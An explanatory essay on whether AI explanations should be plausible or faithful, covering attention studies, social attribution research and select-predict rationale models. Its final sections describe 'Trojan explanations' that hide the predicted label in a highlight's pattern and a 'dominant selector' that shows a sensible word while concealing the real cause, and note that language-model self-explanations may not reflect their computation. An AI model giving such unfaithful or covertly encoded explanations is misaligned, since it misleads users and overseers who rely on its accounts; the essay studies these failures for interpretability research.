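# Should explanations of AI models match what people expect or what the model actually computed?

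## What are the two things an explanation of a model could match?

An AI model computes its output through a very large number of numerical operations, and nobody can tell why it gave one answer rather than another just by reading the numbers. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain these answers. Its explanations range from highlighted words in a document to paragraphs of prose, and people in medicine, commerce and law already have to make decisions based on them.

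*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The model's prediction comes with an explanation, which the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong. For example, it might point to earlier convictions when something else in the file produced the score. The judge would then give legal weight to a reason that had no part in the prediction, and would have less cause to look further than a judge with no explanation.

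The judge has treated two properties as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is accurate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output. The original definition of faithfulness referred to the model's "true reasoning process", but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) redefined it in terms of causes. The newer definition is safer because it does not assume that a network reasons in a way a person would recognise.

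An explanation can match what people expect without matching what the model computed, and vice versa, as two hypothetical loan models show. One refuses an applicant because of the applicant's debts, and the other because of the hour at which the applicant sent the form. Either model could come with an explanation that cites the debts or one that cites the hour.

| Explanation given to the applicant | Debts caused the refusal | The hour caused the refusal |
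|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are too high for your income." | Plausible and faithful | Plausible but unfaithful |
| "You sent the form at three in the morning." | Implausible and unfaithful | Implausible but faithful |

In each row, the explanation is worded the same and only the model differs. An applicant who sees the explanation but not the model cannot tell which column describes their case.

An explanation can also fail to convince because the reader cannot follow it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list of weights describes such a model completely, yet it may mean nothing to a lay reader. Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and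 colleagues, 2026) points out that medical jargon may convince a patient even though a doctor would spot the bad reasoning in it.

### What ties an explanation to the computation

Explanations come in several overlapping kinds, and they differ a good deal in whether anything forces them to track what the model did.

A highlight marks the parts of an input text said to matter for the output. A "select-predict" model connects the highlight to the computation by design. One component picks out words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone, so no unmarked word can have reached the second component, though the design doesn't show what that component did with the marked ones. Other methods derive highlights from the model's behaviour. LIME, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe in *ERASER*, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simpler model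 to the results. Its highlights are based on measurements of the model's behaviour, but the simpler model only approximates that behaviour.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. It may list the words that mattered, lay out steps, or offer a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that would supposedly have changed the answer. Nothing in the design guarantees that the account matches how the model reached its answer, so any link between them is statistical. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the model generates the account in the same way as any other text, without access to information about how the prediction came about. Training also pushes the account towards plausibility. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) observe in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that language models learn from human writing and then from the approval of human raters,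 who reward answers that sound coherent. Self-explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), access to them improved other models' predictions of a model's behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. However, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of framing shifted models' reports about their own state while the state stayed fixed.

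A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. An advantage of the trace over an account written afterwards is that it can influence the answer, because it becomes part of the input from which the model computes that answer. This influence is not guaranteed, so researchers test for it by, for example, cutting the trace short to see whether the answer changes.

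Post-hoc explanations come after the answer, from the same model or another one. They include LIME's explanations and many self-explanations. The connection to the model's computation is weakest in a case Jacovi and Goldberg describe, where a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. This training rewards resemblance to human explanations, so the generator describes the model accurately only by chance.

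Mechanistic interpretability is research that describes a network's internal computation and tests the description by intervening on that computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a well-known example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, showed a Texas feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". To test the hypothesis that the model had used this feature to reach its answer, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put a California one in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the hypothesis had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed as expected.

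Even this connection is inexact. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the graph method, draws its graphs from a "replacement model", a more readable stand-in with parts trained to approximate those of the original. The features therefore belong to the stand-in, although the changed answer came from the original model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that turns a network's activations (the lists of numbers inside it) into English. One copy of the model describes an activation, another rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards a close match to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify an activation while misdescribing what it does, much as "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest even when his glass holds water. The descriptions are fluent because training starts from summaries that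 Claude wrote and penalises drift from their style. An explanation drawn from inside a network can therefore be plausible for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

### How researchers score plausibility

Researchers usually test whether an explanation matches what people expect by asking people to rate it, or by measuring how much it overlaps with text that people have marked as evidence. ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, uses the second method on seven datasets. Its simplest measure is intersection over union, which is the number of words in both the model's span and the person's, divided by the number of words in either. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

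Suppose a person marks words 1 to 6 of a review and the model's highlight covers words 4 to 7. Three words are in both spans and seven are in at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43, which is too low to count as a match. A second measure, token F1, gives partial credit. The person marked three of the four highlighted words (precision 0.75), and the highlight covers three of the person's six (recall 0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.6. For methods that give every word a graded score, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the human-marked words get the top scores. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, lists the same three measures.

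People do not fully agree on this task either. When DeYoung and colleagues compared different people's markings, the average token F1 was 0.87 for checking factual claims and only 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Herrewijnen and colleagues think a single reference marking is the wrong standard for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, where several explanations may be valid.

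Better human markings would not fix the main problem, which is that the formulas leave out the model. Overlap compares an explanation only with a human marking, so two different models with the same explanation get the same score. In the table, "your debts are too high" earns the same rating in both columns. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this "the pitfall of plausibility". A model may also rely on things that no person would use, such as the texture of an image, and an accurate explanation then scores badly because it includes them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports a related warning that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy instead. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that agreement with human markings does not establish what the model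 relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert raters would not help assess an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions because the highlights signal whether the model is right, but the highlights show nothing about how the model reached its output.

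Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model itself, usually from changing something and watching the output. But researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies with different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### From Herman to the attention dispute

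*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) makes an early version of the distinction, between "descriptive" and "persuasive" explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or limits. The later distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is slightly different, because an explanation can become more plausible and more faithful at once, whereas a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense is less accurate by definition.

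Herman's worry was about the field as a whole. If researchers judge explanation methods by how well people like or understand them, the methods that flatter users' expectations will score best, get published and serve as models for the next round. Where the user's own picture of the model is poor, evaluation ends up rewarding resemblance to that picture. One remedy is to work in two steps: build the most accurate explanation first, for instance a decision tree 40 levels deep, and only then cut it to a readable 10, so that the cost of simplifying stays visible. Another is to write the user's expectations into the objective that the explanation method optimises, through the term

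C × Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

where y_user is the output the user expects for input xᵢ, y_expl is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how firmly the user trusts their own judgement. At C = 0 the term vanishes. As C grows, it pulls the explanation towards what the user already believed, and researchers can at least see how hard.

Two years later the distinction was central to a dispute over attention. An attention mechanism gives each input word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the words' internal representations. Researchers had often displayed the weights as a heatmap and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the output.

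Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading. In their main example, a model put high weight on the word "waste" in a negative film review. They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, which is firmly negative. The two words cannot both be mainly responsible for that prediction. Across a large set of film reviews, ranking words by attention correlated only weakly (about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement) with ranking them by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. There were exceptions, such as the records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where altering the weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words there are decisive. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran similar experiments and drew the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy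 guide to importance and not a fail-safe one.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives one review at a time. This left so much freedom that finding alternatives proved little. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, and that the existence of another does not refute it. They then trained complete models to give nearly the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the resulting weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and mostly worse as fixed guides for a simpler network that handles each word separately. On film reviews, that simpler network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained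 to attend differently.

This result shows that the original weights carry information about which words matter for judging a film review, but not that the first network used those words in that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their own adversarial models should make anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation cautious. They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, the experiments mostly concerned small classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so the figures do not carry over to today's language models, although the ambiguity about what "explanation" means still applies to them.

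### Four positions

Those who put causes first hold that an explanation fails if it misstates what produced the output, however well it reads. The recidivism case is a natural example for them. Those who put human expectations first hold that an explanation should make sense of the output through a fitting story, as people do with their own past actions. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this view to the computer scientist Mark Riedl. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives it some psychological support by drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's claim that people settle for a good story and seldom need an accurate one. Agarwal and colleagues say the choice depends on the intended use, so a doctor checking a diagnosis needs faithfulness and a student learning factorials needs plausibility. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for both, which they call "aligned faithfulness". The explanation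 must get the causes right, and the model must also behave as the reader takes the explanation to imply.

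## Why do people read intentions into explanations?

Aligned faithfulness depends partly on the reader, and readers often take an explanation to imply much about a mind behind the behaviour. An applicant who hears that a loan model refused them "because of your debts" may suppose that the model knew what a debt was, doubted that they would repay, and would have approved the loan if they had owed less, though the explanation states none of this. Psychologists call this habit of reading beliefs, goals and intentions into behaviour social attribution, and people do it even with things far simpler than a language model.

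### Triangles with motives

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of them simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in terms of geometry, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The others all described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides indoors until the second man opens the door and they escape together.

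Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. These answers show how closely people agree about the characters, though not whether people see characters unprompted. A last group of 44 saw the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. For example, in one story the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

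The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the film-makers moved a short distance between exposures. Viewers agreed about the triangle's temper, but temper had no part in its movements. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement led to which interpretation, not whether the interpretations were correct, so agreement was a suitable measure. They could not have used it to find out why the triangle moved.

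Heider and Simmel use words such as "fights" and "chases" in their own summary of the film. They explain that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and too hard to understand. Describing movement in terms of intentions is very compact, which may be part of the reason people do it so readily.

### Reasons and causes

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, how people explain behaviour depends largely on whether they think it was intentional. If a woman trips on a step, people look for what caused it, such as ice on the step or tiredness. If she runs down the steps, they usually look for her reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that made running seem a good idea to her. For example, she may have wanted to catch a train and thought it was about to leave.

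Knobe and Malle also separate reasons from causes within the person, especially stable traits. The students who watched the film attributed both to the disc. Most said it went indoors to get away from the fight, which is a reason, and many also called it timid or something similar, which is a trait. Timidity might help explain why the disc hid, but it isn't something the disc would have considered when deciding to hide. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, divide explanations more finely, into seven categories that include goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions.

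An explanation of a model's output can often be read as giving either a cause or a reason. "Because of your debts" might describe a cause, the way ice causes a fall, or the kind of reason a bank manager has. Highlighting the debts in an application supports at most the causal reading. A reader who takes the debts as a reason also assumes that the model treats debt as a sign that someone may not repay, and will expect it to treat unpaid rent similarly. Malle's framework predicts that people will make this kind of assumption, but it can't show that the assumption is correct, since a person can give a well-formed reason for somebody's behaviour and still be wrong.

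*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought this work to the attention of AI researchers with a survey that drew on more than 250 social science publications. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He compares this to inmates running an asylum, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. He also cites Maartje de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This gives designers a reason to write about a system's goals and beliefs, whether or not it has any.

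Miller also found that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and their biases influence the choice. They find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a causal explanation, and the most likely explanation is not always the best one for them. Any short explanation of a neural network has to leave out almost everything, so its usefulness depends heavily on which part the reader was asking about.

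### Why this rather than that?

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Their full question is "why P rather than Q?", where P is the event and Q is an alternative, which he calls the foil. Explanations that answer such questions are called contrastive.

Suppose someone asks why Elmo, the puppet from *Sesame Street*, drank water. "He was thirsty" is a good answer if the questioner expected Elmo to drink nothing, but a poor one if they expected him to drink tea, because thirst would have been just as good a reason to drink tea. A better answer would then be that the tea was too hot or that there was none left. Both answers may be true, but a good answer gives a cause that favoured water over the foil, which is the alternative the questioner expected.

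People often ask why something happened without stating the foil, the case they are comparing it with. In conversation, the other person can guess the foil from context or ask, but the designer of an explanation method has to guess in advance for every user. An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" might mean "rather than accepted", "rather than offered a smaller loan" or "when my neighbour was accepted". If the neighbour owes just as much, the applicant's debts may answer the first question but cannot alone answer the last. An explanation that cites only the debts could therefore be accurate and still mislead the applicant. For this reason, some researchers build highlights around a named foil.

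### What readers fill in

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) used this psychology to test explanation methods. They argue that people understand behaviour through a small set of components, and that if an explanation omits one, readers supply it themselves, often by imagining what they would have thought in the same position.

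Their running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car was going at 50 when a hidden bump threw it off the road. The first component is the internal representation, here the software's record of the limit as 50. The second is what caused that representation, namely the sign, the camera and the debris. The third is an external cause, the bump, which contributed to the crash without affecting how the software represented anything. The last is a contrast case, which serves as the foil. In this example, the contrast is that the car would have driven at 20 with a clean camera.

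An explanation passes the completeness test if it supplies all the components that apply. Jacovi and colleagues examined several common types of explanation and found that each lacked at least one of them. External causes did not apply, because these methods explain only the model, not its surroundings.

| Method | What it supplies | What it leaves to the reader | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
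| Highlights on a text | Words that affected the output | How the model represents those words, and which replacements would matter | In "Best Mexican I've ever had!", the reader takes "Mexican" to matter as a nationality when it matters as a kind of food |
| Influential training examples | A training image that affected the output | What the model represents as common to the two images | The reader thinks a tiger's stripes mattered when something else did |
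| Detecting a concept inside the network | A concept that the model represents | What triggered the concept, and the contrast case | The reader contrasts striped fur with plain fur when the real contrast is with dotted fur |
| Removing a concept to see whether the output changes | A concept that the model represents, and a contrast case | What triggered the concept | The reader thinks a cat's whiskers triggered the "whiskers" concept when blades of grass did |
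| Written rationales from a text generator | A representation, put into words | What triggered it, and the contrast case | "Because it has whiskers" invites the same mistakes about triggers and contrasts |

The mistakes in the table are hypothetical, and Jacovi and colleagues did not run a user study to see how often readers make them. However, they cite an experiment in which both computer-science students who studied AI and people without that training attributed human-like minds to AI systems based on explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

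The test also can't show whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible. It checks whether the parts of a story are present, and Jacovi and colleagues deliberately set aside whether they are true. An applicant whom the loan model refused because of the hour could be told, "Your debts led the model to class you as a high risk, and with smaller debts it would have accepted you." This explanation is entirely false, even though it contains a cause, a representation and a contrast case.

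Jacovi and colleagues rely on interaction to expose such errors. They count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent picture of the model, one that further observations do not contradict. Faithfulness helps with this but is not necessary. This standard is looser than Jacovi and Goldberg's aligned faithfulness, even though both also worked on this paper. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness, and that an explanation of a neural network is unlikely ever to be both completely faithful and readable.

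An applicant who could resubmit the form at the same hour with smaller debts would soon discover that the explanation was wrong. But few applicants can experiment on a lender's model, so their understanding of it may go uncontradicted only because nobody has checked it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that coherence is always relative to the amount of checking, and they leave it to society or regulators to set that amount.

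### Purposes on the road

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues studied the explanations people give and prefer for a car's behavior. They recruited 54 people in the United States to watch short animated traffic scenes, shown from above, and explain a blue car's movements. Each person saw seven of 14 scenes. In one, the car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then comes out from behind a truck. Half the participants read that the blue car was self-driving, and the rest read only that it was a car.

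In response to four prompts about each scene, participants described what the car did, explained why it chose those actions over others to reach its goal, explained how the scene influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would make it act differently. Gyevnar and colleagues call the last three types of answer teleological (about purposes), mechanistic and counterfactual.

People mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained a phrase that the researchers counted as a sign of purpose. This figure is probably too high, because by far the most common phrase was "wait to", and people can say that a car waits at a junction without meaning that it has a plan.

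Another 382 people rated the 986 answers to the other three prompts, each rating 13. An explanation's quality score was the average of its ratings for detail, completeness and how satisfying it was. Explanations from the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than those from the counterfactual prompt, by almost equal margins. Whichever prompt was used, the best predictor of quality was how much raters thought an explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This also best predicted whether raters felt the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

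Explanations could also rate well without citing a purpose. In a scene where the car stops at a crossing, one person wrote that it stopped to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, and this explanation scored an average of 4.8 out of 5. A mechanistic answer about the pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. "It just followed the directions", a response to the teleological prompt, scored 2.06.

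The low scores for counterfactuals are harder to interpret, because that prompt asked people to invent changes rather than explain what the car had done. Earlier experiments had found the opposite preference with simpler systems, such as an algorithm that decides whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a car in traffic as an agent, and so want to hear about its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. It is often efficient, because goals stay the same when circumstances change. For example, a person who wants to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed.

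Raters found no detectable difference in purpose or quality between explanations by writers who had read "self-driving car" and those by writers who had read just "car". This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a human driver would be, because "car" leaves the driver unspecified and every question raters answered about quality referred to a self-driving car.

Like the students in 1944, the people who wrote the explanations saw only moving shapes. They had no access to driving software, and nobody checked their explanations against a model's computation, so the ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether explanations that cite a car's purposes help people predict what it will do next. They also warn that a company could describe a crash in human terms to draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

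### When the output is a surprise

People do not always want an explanation, and the kind they want can depend on whether the output surprised them. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) gave people scenarios involving an automated text classifier and asked which explanation they would prefer in each. One group chose from a list and another answered in their own words. When the output was what they expected, most people wanted no explanation. Most of the rest wanted a factual one, which states the features of the text that led to the output.

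Surprising outputs changed these preferences but produced no clear new favourite. People who chose from the list agreed with each other less than before. Those who wrote freely leaned slightly towards mechanistic explanations, meaning accounts of how the system's internal workings led to the output. In the slides *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, Riveiro (2024) reports that the free-text group had 55 people and concludes that one size does not fit all. The difference between the two groups is also a reason for caution about such research, because how researchers ask about preferences evidently affects what they find.

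The result fits poorly with a simple version of the contrastive theory, in which a user who expected Q but got P would seem to need an explanation of what would have led to Q. Riveiro and Thill tested this idea in an earlier experiment, summarised in Riveiro's slides. Factual explanations suited correct outputs, as they had predicted, but their prediction that counterfactuals would suit incorrect ones failed. Riveiro speculates that people may need to learn how a system works before counterfactuals help them much. This would make sense if a surprising output makes people doubt their understanding of the whole system, not just their guess about one case.

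In *Explainable AI*, a later set of slides, Riveiro describes a review of 95 empirical studies that found varied effects and no common theoretical framework. A slight preference among 55 people is therefore too little to support a general rule. Still, it complicates the idea that matching people's expectations means giving them a familiar story about goals. Some users who see a strange output want to know what happened inside the system. User studies can show that they want this, but finding out what happened requires tests on the model. A user who cannot run those tests may be just as satisfied with a made-up mechanism.

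## How can an explanation be accurate about causes and still mislead?

In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg examine explanations that correctly describe a real step in a model's computation but still give the reader a wrong picture of the model. Their main example is the select-predict model, whose highlights other researchers had accepted as faithful by design.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model from two neural networks. The selector, m_s, reads the whole text x and outputs a mask h, which has a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to hide. The expression h ⊙ x means the text with the mask applied. The predictor, m_p, then gives an answer from the words that remain:

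m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

For the review "Dull plot, superb acting", a mask of 0, 0, 1, 1 would leave only "superb acting", and the predictor might answer "positive". The highlight counts as faithful because no hidden word reaches the predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion". But the selector reads every word, so a hidden word can still affect the answer by changing what the selector highlights.

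Lei and colleagues trained the two networks together on texts and correct answers, with no human highlights to copy. The training favored short, connected highlights. The results still looked sensible. On a sentiment task, the highlights matched human markings with 96% accuracy, compared with 81% for an attention-based method.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether such highlights are useful for disputing a model's decision, debugging the model, and taking its advice. In a dispute, someone argues that the model ignored an important passage, or that the highlighted passage should have led to a different answer. A developer who is debugging wants to know whether the model picked the wrong words or misjudged the right ones, because the two faults need different repairs. Someone taking advice doesn't know the right answer, and either learns from the highlighted passage or uses it to decide how far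 to trust the model.

### A message in the pattern

The selector has access to the whole text, so it can in effect classify a review before the predictor receives anything. It could then highlight words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The predictor would only have to learn where the highlighted words fall, and could ignore what they mean. It would still have received only the highlighted words, as the designers promised, but a reader would wrongly think the prediction was based on their meaning.

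Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. For example, the selector, the part of the model that chooses which text to highlight, could highlight commas for one class and full stops for another. It could also signal a class by leaving out the evidence for all the others. Training rewards correct answers and short highlights, and such codes produce both.

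To see whether real masks contain such information, they trained a separate network to guess a model's answer from the mask alone, without the words. They tried this on Lei and colleagues' model, on a later one by Bastings and colleagues, and on FRESH, a method that trains the selector and the predictor separately. The table gives the percentage of answers guessed correctly. A dash means training failed.

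| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

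The mask alone predicted the answers of Lei and colleagues' model 69.1% of the time on IMDB and 41.4% on AG News, but had almost no predictive value on Evidence Inference. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also helped predict the model's answers on IMDB. They were right 57.8% of the time when taken from the highlighted words, but only 51.2% when taken from the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results show only that a predictor could have used the pattern, not that any did. The pattern might also correlate with the answer without the selector using it to encode the answer. For example, if people who dislike a film tend to say so in their last sentence, a selector that picks out opinions will highlight last sentences more often in negative reviews.

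Liu and colleagues tested what predictors learn. They made a selector pick 10% of each beer review at random and trained a predictor to judge the beer's aroma from these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they held little information about aroma, and the first predictor must have been relying on something else. However, it did much worse on reviews it had not seen, so it may have memorised the training set, which is a different fault from inferring the label from the selector's choice of words.

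In a second, more relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an "attacker" alongside an ordinary select-predict model. The attacker is a second selector that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. It succeeded at a very high rate, though some of these successes may not reveal a fault in the predictor, because a mixed review contains real reasons for the wrong answer. When they also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's picks as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50%. The original selector's highlights then overlapped more with human markings. For reviews of a beer's appearance, for instance, the F1 score was 57.8 instead of 48.8. In an example they admit to having cherry-picked, the ordinary model's selector highlighted only a full stop for a positive verdict.

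*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes another remedy, which is to train the predictor separately so that it cannot learn the selector's code. This probably helps, but the FRESH column suggests that separate training does not remove the information from the mask. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) also found two simple ways to encode the answer in a highlight and still get a top score from an evaluator trained separately on randomly masked text.

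### A sensible word that decided nothing

The second failure is harder to notice than a highlighted full stop, because the highlight looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran", which was common in negative reviews in the training data. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. But this selector learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason to call a review negative. So the selector arrives at "negative" because of "Iran", but highlights "disappointed" and passes that word on.

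The predictor learns to rely on a highlighted word that is reliable only because the selector has already classified the review. Suppose that "disappointed" appears in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones, since people also write "not disappointed". The word alone then indicates a negative review only 60% of the time. If the selector highlights it only in reviews it has already classed as negative, and 90% of those are negative, then "negative" is the right answer 90% of the time when the predictor is given "disappointed".

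Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They say the model has an incentive to lie and to pretend that it made an innocent mistake about "disappointed". That description is itself a social attribution. A training process that rewards both correct answers and human-looking highlights is enough to produce the example, without any intention to deceive.

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) show how easily someone could build such a model on purpose. First, an ordinary opaque classifier reads the whole text and decides the answer. A selector then highlights the three most positive words if the answer was positive, or the three most negative if it was negative. A final classifier reads those three words and repeats the answer. The highlights would look reasonable, but the model would be no easier to understand than the opaque classifier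 inside it.

This undermines all three uses. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models reading a long, mixed review of a book holder. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights several passages, good and bad. A customer might want to argue that the model ignored how sturdy the product was. The customer can't check this with the first model, because sturdiness may have influenced the selector. The claim appears safer with the second model, because its highlight looks like a fair summary from which the predictor drew its own conclusion. But the design doesn't guarantee that the second selector worked any differently from the first.

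Select-predict models also tend to make more mistakes than similar models that read the full text. Lei and colleagues' model made about 22% more errors on IMDB and 33% more on AG News, although the increase varied widely between datasets and methods. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can highlight the reasons for a judgement without judging any worse. A reader who thinks of a model's highlights in this way will not expect that producing them changed the model's answer.

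### Why better-looking highlights are no cure

Jacovi and Goldberg reject demanding more plausible highlights when an explanation highlights a full stop. The "Iran" example shows why, because the pressure to resemble human highlights hid the real cause.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that plausibility is an incentive of whoever gives an explanation, not a property of the explanation itself. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading. Looking convincing serves persuasion, which may be the explainer's goal, but someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer does not need to be persuaded that the answer is right, even when it is. If the explanation describes the steps accurately, that person can judge whether they were sensible. When the answer is wrong, a system built to persuade turns a mistake into something closer to a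 lie, so Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

Their argument is much stronger against training a model to be plausible than against measuring plausibility. Liu and colleagues score highlights mainly by their overlap with human markings, because a model that highlights full stops may still answer accurately. A lone full stop would score badly on this measure, so the measure is useful for catching such highlights. It would not catch "disappointed", because a human annotator might well have marked that word too. Rizzo and colleagues treat plausibility as desirable but not essential.

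### Summary or evidence?

Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose aligned faithfulness, which requires an explanation to be accurate about causes and each step of the causal chain to satisfy constraints set by readers' expectations. These constraints depend on the task and on what the reader wants the explanation for.

Diagrams can mislead in the same way as highlights. Some models answer a question by assembling a chain of small networks with descriptive names and then running it. The diagram of the chain describes the computation exactly, but a reader will misunderstand the model if a component does not do what its name suggests. Rizzo and colleagues explain this by separating evidence from interpretation. A mask or a diagram is evidence, and has no meaning until somebody interprets it. Only the interpretation, such as "the predictor relied on what these words mean", can be aligned or misaligned.

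For highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural readings. A reader may take a highlight as a summary, which somebody made before the question had an answer. Or they may take it as evidence, which somebody picked out afterwards to support an answer. The two readings imply different claims:

| What the reader infers | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted text supports the answer | | Yes |
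| Selection came after the answer | | Yes |
| The highlighted text is enough to reach the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Selection did not depend on the answer | Yes | |
| Selection came before the answer | Yes | |
| The highlight includes all the information behind the answer | Yes | |

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a select-predict model guarantees none of these claims. It looks like a summariser, but if the selector has already predicted the answer, the real order is predict, select, predict. The model could be a true summariser only if the selector had no access to the task, and they knew of no such model.

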